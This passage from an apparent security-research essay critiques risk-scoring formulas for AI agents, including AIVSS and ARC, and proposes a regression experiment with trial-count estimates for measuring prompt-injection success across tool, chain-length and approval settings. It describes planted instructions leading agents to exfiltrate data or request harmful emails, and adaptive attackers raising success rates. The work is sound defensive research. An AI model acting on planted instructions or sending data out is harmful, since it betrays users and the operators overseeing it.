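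OWASP's older Risk Rating method does this too. It averages several ranked factors to get a likelihood and an impact, then multiplies the two (*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, 2024). *LLM in the Middle* (2025) rated the same threats to language-model systems with this method and with CVSS 3.1. Six threats were critical under the OWASP method and none under CVSS, so a company's choice of method could decide whether it treats a threat as an emergency.

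### Counting the same thing twice

The degree-of-autonomy score counts both tools and approvals twice. Its guidance assigns an impact of 10 to an agent that can write directly to a trading system without human confirmation. The write access also raises T, and the lack of confirmation also raises A.

AIVSS similarly counts tool access and autonomy more than once. OWASP tells assessors to include every system the agent can reach through its tools and other agents in the CVSS score, and the tool and multi-agent factors then raise the score again. Acting without approval has its own factor, but it also affects the ratings for natural language and context. The natural language rating is highest when prompts directly drive tool use, and the context rating is highest when outside signals drive "autonomous decisions".

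Double counting can be harmful because it raises some scores more than others, giving extra weight to whichever properties the rubric happens to mention more than once.

### The missing model and attacker

The formulas also differ in which parts of a deployment they cover.

| Formula | Tools | Chain length | Approvals | Model's resistance | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIVSS v0.8 | One factor in ten | No | One factor in ten | No | Threat multiplier and CVSS |
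| Degree of autonomy | Weighted count | No | Autonomy rating | No | No |
| AURA | If the assessor includes them | If included | If included | If included | If included |
| OpenClaw measure | Each exposed interface | No | Only through measured attacks | Measured | Measured |
| ARC | Several dimensions | Partly | Autonomy ratings | No | No |

Leaving out the model is a serious flaw. A company that upgraded from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5, which resisted attacks far better in Anthropic's coding test, would keep the same degree-of-autonomy score and ARC tier. Its AIVSS score would probably stay the same too, unless the assessor counted the upgrade as a mitigation.

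The attacker is also hard to represent with a fixed number. The threat multiplier of 0.97 for a demonstrated attack reduces the AIVSS uplift by only 3%. In the web-browsing tests, by contrast, letting attackers adapt their text raised their success rate against GPT-5.5 more than a hundredfold. Even the OpenClaw measure used predefined attacks, which Jamshidi and colleagues acknowledge may not represent a fully adaptive attacker.

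### Checks against real attacks

One useful test of these formulas is to score many agents, attack them all in the same way, and check whether attacks succeed more often against those with higher scores. None of the formulas comes with a published test of this kind. Narayanan and Nagaraj used a simulated inventory. Satta Chiris and Mishra describe one sample case, a web agent that fills in sign-up forms, but did not attack it. The ARC scores are hypothetical.

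Aviv and colleagues did the most validation, testing AIVSS in two ways. They checked whether eight independent expert raters would assign the same severity bands, and they demonstrated attacks covering all eight threats rated High. Agreement between raters shows only that people apply the rubric consistently. The attacks show that the High threats are real, but not that they are easier to exploit than the Medium threats, because the team made no comparable attempts on those.

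Incident counts would not be a simple substitute. VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance* notes that the number of security advisories appears to depend on adoption and community activity as well as autonomy. A popular agent may have more advisories because more people use and examine it, so a score that predicted advisories well might mostly measure popularity.

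### The case for a rough ordering

Defenders of these formulas can reply that a security team with hundreds of agents needs a starting point, and a rough score may be good enough to separate an agent that trades shares from one that looks up meeting rooms. Filling in a rubric also makes the team list each agent's tools and permissions, which is useful even if the score isn't.

OWASP asks users to act on severity bands instead of decimal scores, and is working on decision trees that would turn those bands into specific actions. ARC defends its strictness by arguing that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one, and that flagging a problem early gives developers time to add safeguards.

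This defence is reasonable when a score only determines which agents a team reviews first, but weaker when a low score lets an agent skip a review. Under the scheme by Narayanan and Nagaraj, agents in the top tier must pass prompt injection tests, while those in the bottom tier need only checks on the distribution of their outputs. The approved email assistant falls in the bottom tier, so nobody would have to test whether a planted message could make it request a harmful email.

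A team could reduce this danger by checking, before it calculates any score, whether the agent reads text from strangers and can also send data out or change something important. If so, the team should test the agent against planted instructions, whatever its score.

### An experiment that could fit a real function

To replace these judgements with estimates, researchers would have to vary tools, chain length and approvals together. One design has 48 configurations:

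| Setting | Versions |
|---|---|
| Tools (4) | 5 or 50 tools, each with or without a tool that can send data out |
| Chain length (4) | 3, 10, 30 or 100 tool calls |
| Approvals (3) | None, an automated reviewer, or a person |

The four tool sets vary the number of tools separately from their kind. The user's tasks would stay the same, except that the longer versions would add harmless steps. Each configuration would face a new adaptive attack with the same budget. The researchers would repeat the whole design for each model.

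They could then fit a logistic regression, a standard model for outcomes that either happen or don't:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = baseline + tools + length + approvals + interactions + scenario

Here p is the probability that an attack succeeds. The next three terms are the estimated effects of each setting. The interactions capture any extra effect of changing settings together, such as a send tool having a larger effect when nobody approves its use. The scenario term accounts for some test situations being easier to attack than others.

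When an agent has no way to send anything out, the success rate for data theft is exactly zero, which no finite estimate in the regression can fit. It would be better to check first which configurations have a complete path for data theft, then fit the data theft regression only to those. A regression for attacks with other goals, such as misleading the user, could still cover all 48 configurations.

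Recording each stage of an attack, as in the earlier four-factor decomposition, would also show how a setting produced its effect. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose other measures that researchers could calculate from the same records, including "Unsafe Action Rate" and "Time-to-Contain".

### How many trials it would take

Small differences in attack success are expensive to detect. Suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time in one configuration and 2% in another. The number of trials needed in each is:

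n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The two success rates are p₁ and p₂, and m is their average. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The formula requires about 2,300 independent trials per configuration, or about 111,000 for all 48. Testing three models would require about 334,000 trials.

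That is a lot of trials, but the LLMail-Inject contest drew about 371,000 submissions in its main phase. Researchers could also compare the averages of two tool sets by pooling the 12 configurations that use each one, which would cut the total to about 9,300 trials. Detecting interactions would still take many trials. If attacks succeeded 1% of the time in three configurations and 2% in a fourth that combined a send tool with no approvals, detecting the extra percentage point would take about 3,900 trials in each of the four.

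These figures assume that trials are independent, but repeated runs of one scenario usually aren't. With ten runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the full design would need 3.7 times as many trials, or about 412,000 per model. Using more scenarios with fewer runs of each would reduce the number of trials needed.

A stronger attacker could reduce the number of trials the experiment needs. If persistent attacks succeeded 30% of the time in one configuration and 40% in another, about 360 trials of each would be enough to tell them apart, or about 17,000 trials in the full design. But each trial could involve up to 64 tries, so the full design could take about 1.1 million agent runs.

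Human approval would be the hardest part to run at scale. About 37,000 of the 111,000 trials would need a person, while Anthropic's experiment used 1,053 testers. Researchers could instead collect the harmful requests that agents made, mix a sample of them with many routine requests, and measure how often people approved the harmful ones. The share of harmful requests in the mix would have to be realistically low.

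Finally, the researchers would need to test the fitted function on configurations that weren't used to fit it, such as an agent with 20 tools or a different kind of send tool. If it predicted the attack success rates for those configurations well, a company could use it to compare deployments of the same model against a similar attacker. A new model would require at least some new trials, because its resistance to attacks could change both the baseline and the effect of each setting.
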